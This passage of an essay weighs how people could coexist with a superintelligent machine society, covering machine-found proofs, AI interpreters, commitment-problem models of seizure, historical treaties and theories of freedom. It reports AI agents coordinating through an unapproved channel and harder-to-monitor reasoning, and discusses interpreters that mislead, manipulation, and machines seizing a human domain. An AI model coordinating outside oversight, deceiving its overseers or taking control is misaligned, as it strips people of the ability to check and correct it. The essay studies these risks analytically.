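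Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For instance, one estimate in the paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Hansen believes the code solves the problem but differs from the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The three mathematicians also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text, though this does not rule out one that is reliable on most of the texts people write.

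### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person nearly 600 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Specialists certified it the next day, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted that nobody does, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

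Alpöge's proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, so it is stronger than the October result about the zeta function. Mathematicians had only about six weeks to study one machine result before a stronger one appeared.

Their progress with the rest of October's manuscripts has been uneven. Leech and colleagues found that someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check on the zeta result within days, and that a follow-up paper soon appeared. Other results are useful but hard to follow. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. He did not know whether anyone understood the proof, which was still unverified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*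 (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who said that one of the papers "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gives two reasons why people might not understand a proof. The explanation may be poor, or the proof may be too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. Better writing would fix a poor explanation, and researchers could divide a very complex proof among themselves, as they already do with some human mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups takes up tens of thousands of pages, and no single person had fully understood it when the start-up Axiom Math translated it into Lean. The company says the translation revealed 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

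### Concepts that people lack

In the hardest case, humans would not understand even a perfect explanation. Chiang (2000) imagines this in a one-page story in *Nature*, written as an editorial in a scientific journal. In the story, gene therapy before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their findings through a direct link between brains that ordinary people cannot use. Journals print translations, but even the most brilliant humans find them puzzling. No human has submitted original research for 25 years. The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman work by deciphering the translations or taking apart metahuman devices to learn how they work.

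The humans in the story are well off and in no danger, but they can no longer understand the science or take part in discovery. The editorial suggests that they might still notice uses for metahuman science that metahumans would overlook, such as a therapy that would let adults raise their own intelligence step by step. They would be much worse off if they had to decide whether a metahuman project was safe.

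There is little sign so far that AI has reached such concepts. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the mathematician Henry Yuen describes an OpenAI proof of a result he had left open in 2016. The proof started from his paper and went further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew. He expected to need time to digest it, and found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. People were also working close behind the machines. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result on the Unique Games problem when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

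Mathematicians' present difficulties therefore come mostly from volume and poor explanation. These difficulties are weak evidence about whether people could follow a later machine society, because today's models learned their mathematics from people. Machines that had spent decades developing ideas for one another would have less reason to keep those ideas learnable by people.

It is also unusually easy to rely on machines in mathematics, because people can use a proof checker to confirm that a proof is correct without understanding it. No such program can check whether a machine society's plan for the asteroid belt is wise, or whether the society will keep a promise.

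### When agents form a society

Inspectors who understood every agent in a machine society could still fail to predict what the agents would do together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), using groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

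The groups nevertheless settled on shared names. Some names won more often than others even when agents tested alone had no preference between them, so the bias came from the interaction. A committed minority could also switch a whole group to a new name, although the size of the minority needed varied widely between models. Tests of individual agents would have missed the bias, but anyone watching the group could see which name it had chosen. Real conventions could be harder to spot. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, so an inspector searching for messages between them would have found no agreement.

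Outsiders can also mistake human activity for machine activity. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and drew attention when agents appeared to found religions and complain about humans. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind its 1.5 million registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting on their own. Agents left alone checked the site at regular intervals, and instructions from a person disturbed that pattern. Li traced six widely shared episodes, and none had clearly started with an autonomous agent. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence that a person was involved, but the study is a good reason not to treat Moltbook as a society that machines built on their own.

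In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated through a channel that the company had not approved. Developers can sometimes detect such behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works through a task. But in September, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Could trusted AIs interpret for people?

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI will become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs, since a language model can break a hard argument into parts. An AI interpreter could explain a machine society's decisions in the same way. It would not need the power to act on what it read, so people could test it more safely than a guardian whose benevolence they had to verify beforehand. But they would need to know that it gave the machines' real reasons and left out nothing that would change a reader's mind.

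Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, explains why a machine society would be hard for humans to follow. In his theory, every agent has its own internal language, which other agents cannot observe. Two agents may use the same word to mean different things, and a go-between does not reliably pass on what it receives. A small, fixed vocabulary makes meanings more precise but limits what anyone can say. An interpreter that reported only temperatures and tonnages would be easy to check, but it couldn't explain why a machine society was building something.

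Current models make both kinds of mistake that an interpreter should avoid. The chatbot that Bastounis and colleagues tested produced a correct proof, but the proof did not faithfully represent the argument they had supplied. And when the *Information Age* writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the most prominent October results, the model called it "a serious hallucination". An interpreter weaker than the system it reads may reject valid work because it cannot follow it. A person who also cannot follow the work would not know whether to believe the interpreter or the original.

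People could test an interpreter by planting cases with known answers in the record. If it correctly reported all of 300 planted breaches, they could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of breaches like those. The test works only if the interpreter cannot tell the planted cases from real ones, and it provides little evidence about kinds of breach that nobody thought to plant.

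People could also test explanations by using them to make predictions. Suppose an interpreter says that machines closed a factory because copper had become expensive. If copper then gets cheaper and the factory stays shut, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. If the interpreter's reports are accurate, people who read them should forecast the machines' behaviour better, over hundreds of cases, than people who don't. But an interpreter could still explain ordinary matters accurately and mislead people about the few that matter most.

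Interpreters from different developers could check one another. They should work separately, because Ashery and colleagues' agents developed shared biases by interacting. If the interpreters disagreed, people would know where to look more closely. But like guardians with similar training, they might all share the same flaw.

People would be safest if they asked interpreters for evidence they could check by simpler means, as Lean does with proofs. An interpreter that reported a new mine on an asteroid could say where to point a telescope. This would work for many physical facts, but not for motives or for ideas that people could not grasp. In Chiang's story, scientists have good reason to trust one human translation of decade-old metahuman papers, because experiments confirm it. They have less reason to trust what they learn about a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, because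 they study it with a neutrino detector that metahumans designed and no human understands.

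## Would the stronger side keep to the boundary?

Even if people could see exactly what a machine society was doing, they could not be sure it would keep a promise to stay on its side of the boundary. Two sides of equal strength might both gain from such a promise. If one side later becomes much stronger, it may gain more by breaking the promise, and the weaker side can foresee this from the start. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody can yet observe this problem between humans and machine societies, so the evidence comes from models and from how strong human groups have treated weaker ones and other species.

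### Why shifting power undermines promises

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that nobody can enforce the deal both sides would prefer to war. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Repeated meetings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and cannot retaliate.

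The side that is losing strength may be the one that attacks. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this happens when power shifts by a large amount in a short time. If both sides care enough about the future, the weakening side prefers war now when

shift in the chance of winning × share of resources that survives a war > share that a war destroys

Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of defeating a young machine society, and a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources. If people fight now, they can expect to end up with 64 percent of today's resources (0.8 × 0.8). If they wait and their chance of winning falls to 40 percent, the machines could expect 48 percent from a war (0.6 × 0.8) and can demand that much, leaving people with 52 percent. People therefore do better by attacking at once. If their chance fell only to 60 percent, waiting would leave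 them with 68 percent, and they would keep the peace.

This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, the weakening side is less afraid of a later attack than of the peace terms it will have to accept. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise suggests that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt changes in power. A machine society that became dominant in a year would therefore be more dangerous than one that took a century, partly because people might attack it first.

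### A model of the stronger side's choice

Now suppose the machines are already stronger. They would gain *V* each year from holding the human domain, or *g* each year from dealing with the people in it. Seizing the domain costs *c*, which they pay once. A gain next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same gain today. Over time, dealing with people is worth *g* ÷ (1 − *d*), while seizing the domain is worth *V* ÷ (1 − *d*) − *c*. The machines do at least as well by respecting the boundary if

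*c* ≥ (*V* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *V* is 3, *g* is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the boundary holds as long as seizure would cost at least 20. If the two sides have no dealings, *g* is zero and the threshold rises to 30, so the human domain would have to be 50% more costly to seize.

Patience makes the boundary less secure in this model. If *d* rises to 0.99, the threshold with dealings goes from 20 to 200, because the machines bear the losses from a seizure only once but value its gains far into the future. Patience helped to keep the peace in Salib and Goldstein's trading game, because an attacker won a single prize and gave up a long series of deals. Land and sunlight are more like a permanent income than a single prize, so a patient machine society is not necessarily a safe neighbour.

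As the machines grow stronger, they would lose less by seizing what people have, so *c* falls. Suppose it starts at 40 and falls by 10 percent a year. It drops below 30 after three years and below 20 after seven. The machines would not attack as soon as seizure became profitable, because *c* would be lower still the next year. By waiting a year they lose *V* − *g*, and with these numbers they save 19 percent of *c*. They would therefore wait until *c* fell to about 10.5, which takes 13 years, four years longer than they would wait without trade. Their good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of what they will do at the end of it.

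A regard for humans that did not depend on their usefulness could make the boundary permanent. If the machines value leaving people alone at *r* a year, the condition becomes

*c* ≥ (*V* − *g* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *g* + *r* is at least as large as *V*, the machines respect the boundary however patient they are, even if seizure would take no effort or resources. Trade alone could be enough if *g* were large, but *g* would probably shrink as machines learned to do without people. The machines' regard for people, *r*, could be slight if *V* were small, as it might be for a society with a whole solar system to use. But it would have to be regard for people's independence, because machines that cared only about human health or happiness might cross the boundary to improve them.

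### The Black Hills

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 ended a war in which the Sioux had forced the US Army to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. The United States set aside most of what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Sioux could give up this land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed.

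In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the hills, which greatly raised *V*. Soldiers turned miners away at first, but President Grant, who had not been in office when the treaty was made, privately decided to stop resisting them. The government tried to buy the hills, failed, and went to war. After the Sioux and their allies defeated Custer in June 1876, Congress cut off the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the land. The Sioux had lost many of their horses and weapons and needed the rations to survive. Only 10 percent of the men signed a new agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty.

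The example of the rations applies to any human domain that lives on payments from machines. In the model, dealings protect people by raising *g*, but depending on the other side for food makes people easier to defeat, which lowers *c*. A domain that sold something to machines and grew its own food would be safer than one that sold nothing and lived on a dividend.

The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a law allowing it in 1920, and they lost in 1942. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus interest. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* gives the interest as $88 million and calls it compound, but that sum matches simple interest at 5 percent over 103 years. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion. The Sioux want the land back and have refused the money, which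 has grown to more than $2 billion.

A penalty that comes so late does little to deter anyone. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the entire 1980 award would have been worth about $690,000 in 1877, or 4 percent of the value of the land.

### The Amish

The same court gave another minority much better protection. The Old Order Amish, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade and trained them for rural life instead. Wisconsin required attendance until age 16 and convicted three parents, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). According to Teaching American History's edited version of the opinion, the ruling excused the young people of a whole religion from a general law.

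Wisconsin lost very little, since the dispute concerned a year or two of schooling for a small number of children. The Amish also had sympathetic outsiders to help them. Because many Amish object to going to court, a committee led by a Lutheran minister organised their defence. Wisconsin was also not the strongest party, because federal judges could overrule it. The Sioux, by contrast, faced the national government, which decided for itself when they could sue.

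### North Sentinel Island

The people of North Sentinel, an island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off most visitors with bows and arrows. India claims the island but does not govern it. A 1956 regulation protects the tribes of the Andaman Islands, and India forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel. Indian officials used to leave gifts there, and had a friendly meeting with the islanders in 1991, but ended the visits later that decade. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. India did not punish the islanders, and in 2025 it arrested another American who had landed there.

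The people of North Sentinel Island can deter a fisherman with arrows, but India could easily take the island by force. They are safe because India has little use for the land, and because many Indians think outsiders should leave them alone. Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, had land around a good natural harbour, where the British founded a penal settlement in 1858. Disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from an estimated several thousand people to about 50 today. That history has strongly influenced India's policy towards North Sentinel.

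North Sentinel is unusual. It is famous because its people are still isolated, while most groups that lost their land or died out are much less well known.

### Nature reserves

Wild animals cannot trade for a reserve, sue for it or defend it against an army, so nature reserves come closest to showing what the stronger side's restraint alone can achieve. Governments have created many of them. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement* counts more than 200,000, covering 14.9 percent of the world's land and inland waters, up from a handful in 1900.

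Governments also take protection away by permitting more human activity in a reserve (downgrading), shrinking it (downsizing) or ending its legal protection (degazettement). The article describes all three as widespread but underreported, so any count is likely to be too low. *Representation of Ecological Systems within the Protected Areas Network* reports that about 60 American national parks have been delisted or downgraded since 1916. Even famous parks have lost protection when someone needed their resources. In 1913 Congress let San Francisco dam the Hetch Hetchy valley, in Yosemite National Park, for its water supply.

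Imperfect protection has still helped. *Role of protected areas in mitigating range loss and local extinctions* compared the ranges of 483 land mammal species in the 1970s with their current ranges. On average, a species had disappeared from a third of its range by 2015. Species died out locally half as often in places that governments had protected throughout as in similar unprotected places. Comparing similar places matters because governments tend to put reserves on land that nobody wants, where animals would have survived better anyway. The comparison can't remove every such difference, and a human domain would need protection that does much more than halve the rate of loss.

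### Would the same protections work against machines?

In these cases, land was most often protected by its low value, and that protection ended whenever someone found a use for it. Machines might find new uses for ordinary rock or seawater much faster than prospectors found gold. On the other hand, American settlers wanted the same rivers and farmland as the people they displaced, while machines would have many more places to go, including asteroids.

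Courts protected the Amish because Wisconsin was subject to a stronger authority, but the strongest machine society would not be subject to one. If several machine societies had similar strength, however, each might defend the human domain to keep the others from taking it. Siam, now Thailand, survived between the British and French empires partly for this reason. In 1896 the two empires agreed that neither would send troops into its central region, although Siam lost much of its outlying territory to both. But rivals can also agree to divide a territory, as Prussia, Austria and Russia did with Poland in three stages, taking the last of it in 1795.

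Sympathy came from members of the stronger society who could imagine themselves in the weaker group's position. Machines might be unable to do this, or have no reason to care if they could. A machine society might also become strong enough to ignore a treaty within months of signing it, whereas nineteenth-century Americans took decades to reach that point with the Sioux.

Other differences could help people. Machines would not carry smallpox or measles, which killed many of the people that European settlers met. They could also keep promises more consistently than a democracy, where voters can replace the leaders who made them. And a machine society might control its members more easily than the US government, which signed the Fort Laramie Treaty and then had to restrain thousands of gold miners who had never agreed to it. But copies that broke away to pursue their own goals would create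 the same problem.

### What would make a boundary more credible

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe it will be kept. One way to make backing out costly is a deposit. In the model with dealings, machines that would lose assets worth 20 by crossing the boundary would respect it even if seizure were otherwise free. The loss would have to be immediate, unlike the payment for the Black Hills. The deposit would also have to be held where the machines could not take it back by force, which becomes harder to arrange as they grow stronger.

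AI agents could act as commitment devices, since their developers can program them to carry out a promise under complex conditions. If people could inspect the machines' internal workings and confirm that the machines would keep to the boundary, they would have better evidence than any human government can give about its successors. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make commitments is "dual-use". A faction of machines could bind itself to attack unless people surrendered their land, and people would have to believe the threat.

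A rising power can also reassure others by limiting its own strength. Fearon observes that this may be in the rising power's interest, because it removes the others' reason to attack early. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A machine society could leave the manufacture of advanced chips to humans, so that it could not expand quickly without their help. This would slow the shift in power that Powell identifies as the cause of war, but only until the machines could build their own chip factories.

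People should also be careful about which places they give up. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to hand over a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell shows that trading territory need not cause war if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly, but that a single large shift can cause one. People could therefore lease out ordinary fields with less risk than power stations or rocket launch sites.

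Arming the human domain would raise the cost of seizing it, but would also give the machines something to guard against. Powell points out that a state may prefer to eliminate a threat if deterring it for ever would cost more. If the machines had to spend 1 a year on guarding against people, the threshold in the model would rise by 10, so the weapons would be worth having only if they added at least 10 to the cost of seizure. Defences that could not be used to attack would be better, as would a verified promise not to build a rival superintelligence.

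None of these measures has to remove all doubt to prevent an early war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that reassuring them would be hard if they were very confident that America would gain such an advantage and use it to trample them, but that guarantees could work well if they were unsure. Machines could reassure people in the same way while people were still strong enough to attack. After that, the machines would have much less reason to offer guarantees, so people would need to put the deposits, inspections and limits in place before the balance of power changed.

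## Would people in a human domain be free?

Suppose the machines never cross the boundary, and everyone in the human domain has plenty to eat, excellent medicine and a free choice of occupation. Philosophers would still disagree about whether these people were free, because they disagree about what freedom is. Nobody can study such a place, so the arguments rely on thought experiments and a few surveys of what people say they want today.

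### Two accounts of freedom

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin popularized the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. He compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person. If the machines don't interfere with anything people could do inside the human domain, those people are free on this view, however powerful the machines are.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this leaves something out. He considers a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him orders. The slave lives as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's choices and the other can't control whether it does. In his view, people are free only if nobody dominates them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, quotes his demand that there be "no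 doorkeeper who can close a door" with almost no difficulty or penalty.

Pettit also objected that, on Berlin's account, the slave can make himself freer by flattering his master, because freedom requires only that his options stay open. To avoid annoying the machines, people in a human domain might similarly cancel a telescope, keep books that criticize them out of schools or vote against a politician who talks of expansion. The machines would not have interfered, but people would be arranging their lives around the machines' power.

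The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the view of freedom as non-interference by counting likely interference as well as actual interference. In their view, the slave is less free if his master would probably punish him for insolence, but a superintelligence that was almost certain never to interfere would take away almost no freedom. This defence works better for a person than for a civilisation. If the chance of interference is 1 in 10,000 each year, someone who lives for 80 years has about a 0.8 percent chance of experiencing it. Over 10,000 years, the chance that the domain experiences it at least once is about 63 percent. The two accounts therefore disagree much more about a single life than about the long run.

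### Could people check a superintelligence?

Pettit thinks a state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if they share control over it equally. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with limited legal powers, under a constitution that lets humans suspend or dissolve its role. Rost concludes that people could not have this kind of control over it, even if it sincerely tried to do its job.

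Rost compares this machine with a central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, question its governor and change its mandate. If the bank explains its reasoning badly, they can still judge its results and replace its leaders. To follow a superintelligence's reasons, judge its results or contest its decisions, people would need to be able to evaluate it independently. If they couldn't, all three checks would fail.

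Rost's machine governs people, whereas a machine society beyond a boundary only lives beside them. The human domain's inhabitants would have an easier job than Rost's legislators, because they could notice a robot on their farmland even if they couldn't judge machine policy, but noticing the robot would not stop it. Pettit has applied his theory to relations between states, and a great power can dominate a small neighbour without governing it.

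It would help if the machines had to forfeit deposits for crossing the boundary, since they would otherwise lose almost nothing by interfering. Rost's own suggestion is to have several AIs check one another. That may also help with an objection that the philosopher Thomas Simpson raised against Pettit in 2017. Simpson argued that any large enough group of citizens could gang up on someone, so if unused power is enough for domination, nobody can ever be free. One reply is that a scattered crowd cannot act until it organises. The same reply could apply to independent machine societies that would find it hard to combine against people, but not to a single superintelligence, which needs no organising. Even with several societies, people would be like Siam between two empires, relying on a balance of power they did not control.

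### Is a superintelligence like the weather?

People already live with forces they cannot control, such as earthquakes or an asteroid that could end civilisation. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov writes that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail, "and yet physics doesn't coerce human will". A superintelligence could likewise run the world and make non-coercion one of its aims.

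In a follow-up, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that people don't lose their agency just because something else predicts their actions or carries them out. He suggests that a superintelligence could learn what a woman really wants by considering many possible histories of her life, leaving out those in which someone rewrites her brain. It could not make her decisions for her in those histories, because they would no longer be hers. This would protect her only if the superintelligence wanted to follow her decisions, and she would have no way to make it do so.

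Pettit separates natural obstacles from domination because nature has no will. A drought limits what a farmer can grow, but trying to please it would not help him. The comparison with nature therefore fits machines better if they cannot respond to what people do. A machine society would be like a mountain range to the people living beside it if it had redesigned itself so that it could never cross the boundary. But if it watched them and decided each year whether to leave them alone, it would be like the kindly master.

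Machines could also influence people across the boundary through messages alone. *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an online discussion, includes an extreme example. A well-meaning superintelligence calculates that it would be very slightly better for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, so it arranges the events leading up to the decision to ensure the person chooses the earlier time. The contributor calls this a total loss of control, though not necessarily of agency. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so he would say the machine both had power over that person and used it. To prevent this, a boundary would have to limit what machines could tell people, which would also cut people off from useful advice.

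### Who has agreed to this?

In her November 2026 essay *Handing over humanity*, Teslo describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a big laboratory. He expected that, if people were lucky, a benevolent AI would rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he feared extinction more. Teslo finds it striking that even optimists offer so little. In their futures people are safe and comfortable, but she cannot see what democracy would mean, how people would remain useful to one another, or what role most of humanity's consent would play. According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), she also argues that a permanent transfer of authority could stop later generations from making their own choices.

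She is objecting to handover, but the objection also applies to separation. People born in a human domain would inherit borders that they, and perhaps their ancestors, had no say in.

Polls suggest that Americans do not want to give up control of AI. In an AP-NORC survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports that a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. These polls cover one country, and people might answer differently if the alternative were war, but they are good evidence that people have not silently agreed to give up control.

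AI companies have consulted the public only on narrower questions than whether anyone should build such machines. Obsolete describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic could decide what to do with their answers.

A defender of handover could reply that nobody consented to the present arrangement. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that people no more consent to a government by staying in the country than a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Ordinary people also have little power to lose. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. And refusing a handover might not keep humans in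 charge. An essay on morally reflective AIs in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, warns that amoral, profit-maximising AIs could take most of the world's resources.

The reply is right about single voters but not about voters acting together, who regularly remove governments. They can also change their minds, whereas a handover might be impossible to reverse. Rost discusses a theory that treats the state as a trustee, which the people it serves need not have chosen but must be able to dismiss. If that is the right standard, a single referendum before a permanent handover would not be enough. A separation agreement would meet the standard more easily if each generation could renegotiate the boundary, though the machines would have to accept the result.

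### A good life and a tiny share

Nesov thinks people could live very well without power. Farm animals suffer because people profit from using them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to treat them badly. Like Christiano, Nesov thinks slight concern for people would be enough, like the concern humans might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

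People would lose nearly all the matter and energy that could be used to shape the future. Nesov cites an estimate that civilisation could reach about four billion galaxies. If each held 100 billion stars, a humanity confined to the Sun would have one star in 4 × 10²⁰. Even with an entire galaxy, it would have only one part in four billion. People who wanted to grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs would run out of material, and in the very distant future a small share would support fewer lives or be used up sooner.

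A commenter objected that this outcome is fragile, because machines that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and machines that valued them slightly more would share power. But the outcome may hold across a wider range of values. A machine society could give people a trillionth of its resources, or a billion times as much, a thousandth, and in both cases people would have little influence over the society as a whole.

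It is hard to say who would be worse off. Suppose everyone alive today lives longer and better beside the machines than they would have without them. The people who might have settled other galaxies will never exist, so they cannot be worse off. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, so this outcome would not be worse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit challenged this view with the example of a community that uses up its resources to live better for a couple of centuries. Its choice changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people in the poorer centuries that follow would never have existed under a more careful policy, so if their lives are worth living, using up the resources has not made them worse off. Yet most readers think the community did something wrong. If they are right, humanity could make a bad bargain over the galaxies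 without harming anyone in particular. Parfit's later generations live much worse than earlier ones, so the example is less troubling for separation if later generations have good lives, as Nesov supposes.

Some living people could lose too. If medicine let them live for millions of years, limited resources would eventually restrict what they themselves could become. But they would benefit from such medicine only if it arrived before they died. Nesov argues that humanity could wait, perhaps for 1,000 years, and then keep far more of the universe. Without life extension or revival, everyone alive today would be dead by then. The choice is therefore between the interests of people alive today and a larger future for their descendants, and people who care about both have no neutral way to compare them.

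### Would there be anything worth doing?

Freedom is worth less to people who have no reason to use it. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that robots could produce a "crisis of moral patiency". A moral patient is someone others can help or harm, while a moral agent acts and takes responsibility. Danaher fears that people who leave more and more to machines will become less able and willing to act for themselves, until they mostly receive what machines provide. A reader of Nesov's follow-up similarly worried that people who deferred to AI would never develop skills such as controlling their short-term urges.

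In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines technology so advanced that effort is unnecessary even outside paid work. A drug could replace exercise, and a machine could choose a better present for a friend than the giver could. Bostrom thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities people enjoy for their own sake would survive. Purpose would be harder to keep, but people could set themselves artificial goals, as climbers do when they climb a mountain that has a cable car. Some real purposes might also remain, because a machine cannot take your place at the wedding of a friend who wants you there, or keep your promise to do something yourself.

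In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher also suggests that people could flourish by playing games, since players still learn skills and make choices. But games would restore only part of what he fears people would lose, because a chess player isn't responsible for another person's health the way a nurse is.

Separation could keep such responsibilities real. If a human domain supplied itself, a failed harvest would mean hunger, and people would need farmers and nurses as they do now. But machines outside it could probably do this work much better. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If the domain refused machine medicine to give its doctors something to do, their work would be close to a game in this sense, and patients would have good reason to object.

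If the machines refused to trade, people would have to do the work themselves, but they would not have chosen the hardship that made it necessary. A better compromise might be to import medicines and keep people in charge of schools, kitchens, building and local government, where a worse result is usually tolerable. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Amodei making a similar point about ordinary life, that people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better. People in such a domain would have less work they strictly had to do, but they could still depend on one another.

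### Personal, collective and long-run agency

Personal agency has the best chance of surviving. People who could choose their work, partners and beliefs would be free on Berlin's account. On Pettit's account, their freedom would be insecure, though less so if the machines would lose a great deal by crossing the boundary. People could also lose personal agency to other people. A domain that banned machine medicine or stopped its members from leaving would interfere with them directly, even if the machines never did. And if machines steered people without their noticing, as in Bernal's zoo, they could be unfree on either account while believing they were free.

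Collective agency would be less secure, because communities could vote it away. Rost describes how this might happen under a superintelligence with limited powers. A legislature sees it manage floods well and asks it to run the water supply too. Then an epidemic breaks out, and the machine acts beyond its mandate and gets permission afterwards. Each decision may be democratic and sensible, but together they leave the legislature with less to decide. A boundary would slow this process only if people kept to it when machine help was most attractive. People would still have no say in matters that crossed the boundary, such as how much sunlight machines in space could block.

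People would lose most of their long-run agency, and not only on Pettit's account. If they sent a ship to another star and machines turned it back, that would plainly be interference. Being content to stay would not make people freer, since Berlin denied that someone can become free by giving up the desire to leave. An early agreement to leave space unclaimed, as in the night-watchman proposal, would preserve more of this agency, but a promise about distant galaxies would be even harder to enforce than one about farmland.

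## How humans could govern their own domain

People in a human domain could lose control through their own decisions as well as through outside interference. They would have to decide what to make and what to import, which decisions to keep away from machines, who should negotiate with the machine society, and how much their communities could differ. No such domain exists, so the evidence comes from emergency planning, existing laws and tests of today's AI agents.

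### What to supply without machines

To survive a break with the machine economy, a human domain would have to provide its own food, water, power and medicine. People could still use tractors, pumps and ordinary computers, as long as they could build and repair them. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* recommends supply chains for essentials that do not depend on superintelligence, and arrangements that let people take back any critical infrastructure they hand over, but it does not estimate the cost.

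Governments already plan for shorter breaks. In July 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published advice with Australian and other partners on isolating vital systems during an attack (CISA, 2026). The agency wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control, Cybersecurity Dive reports. It also advises them to assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

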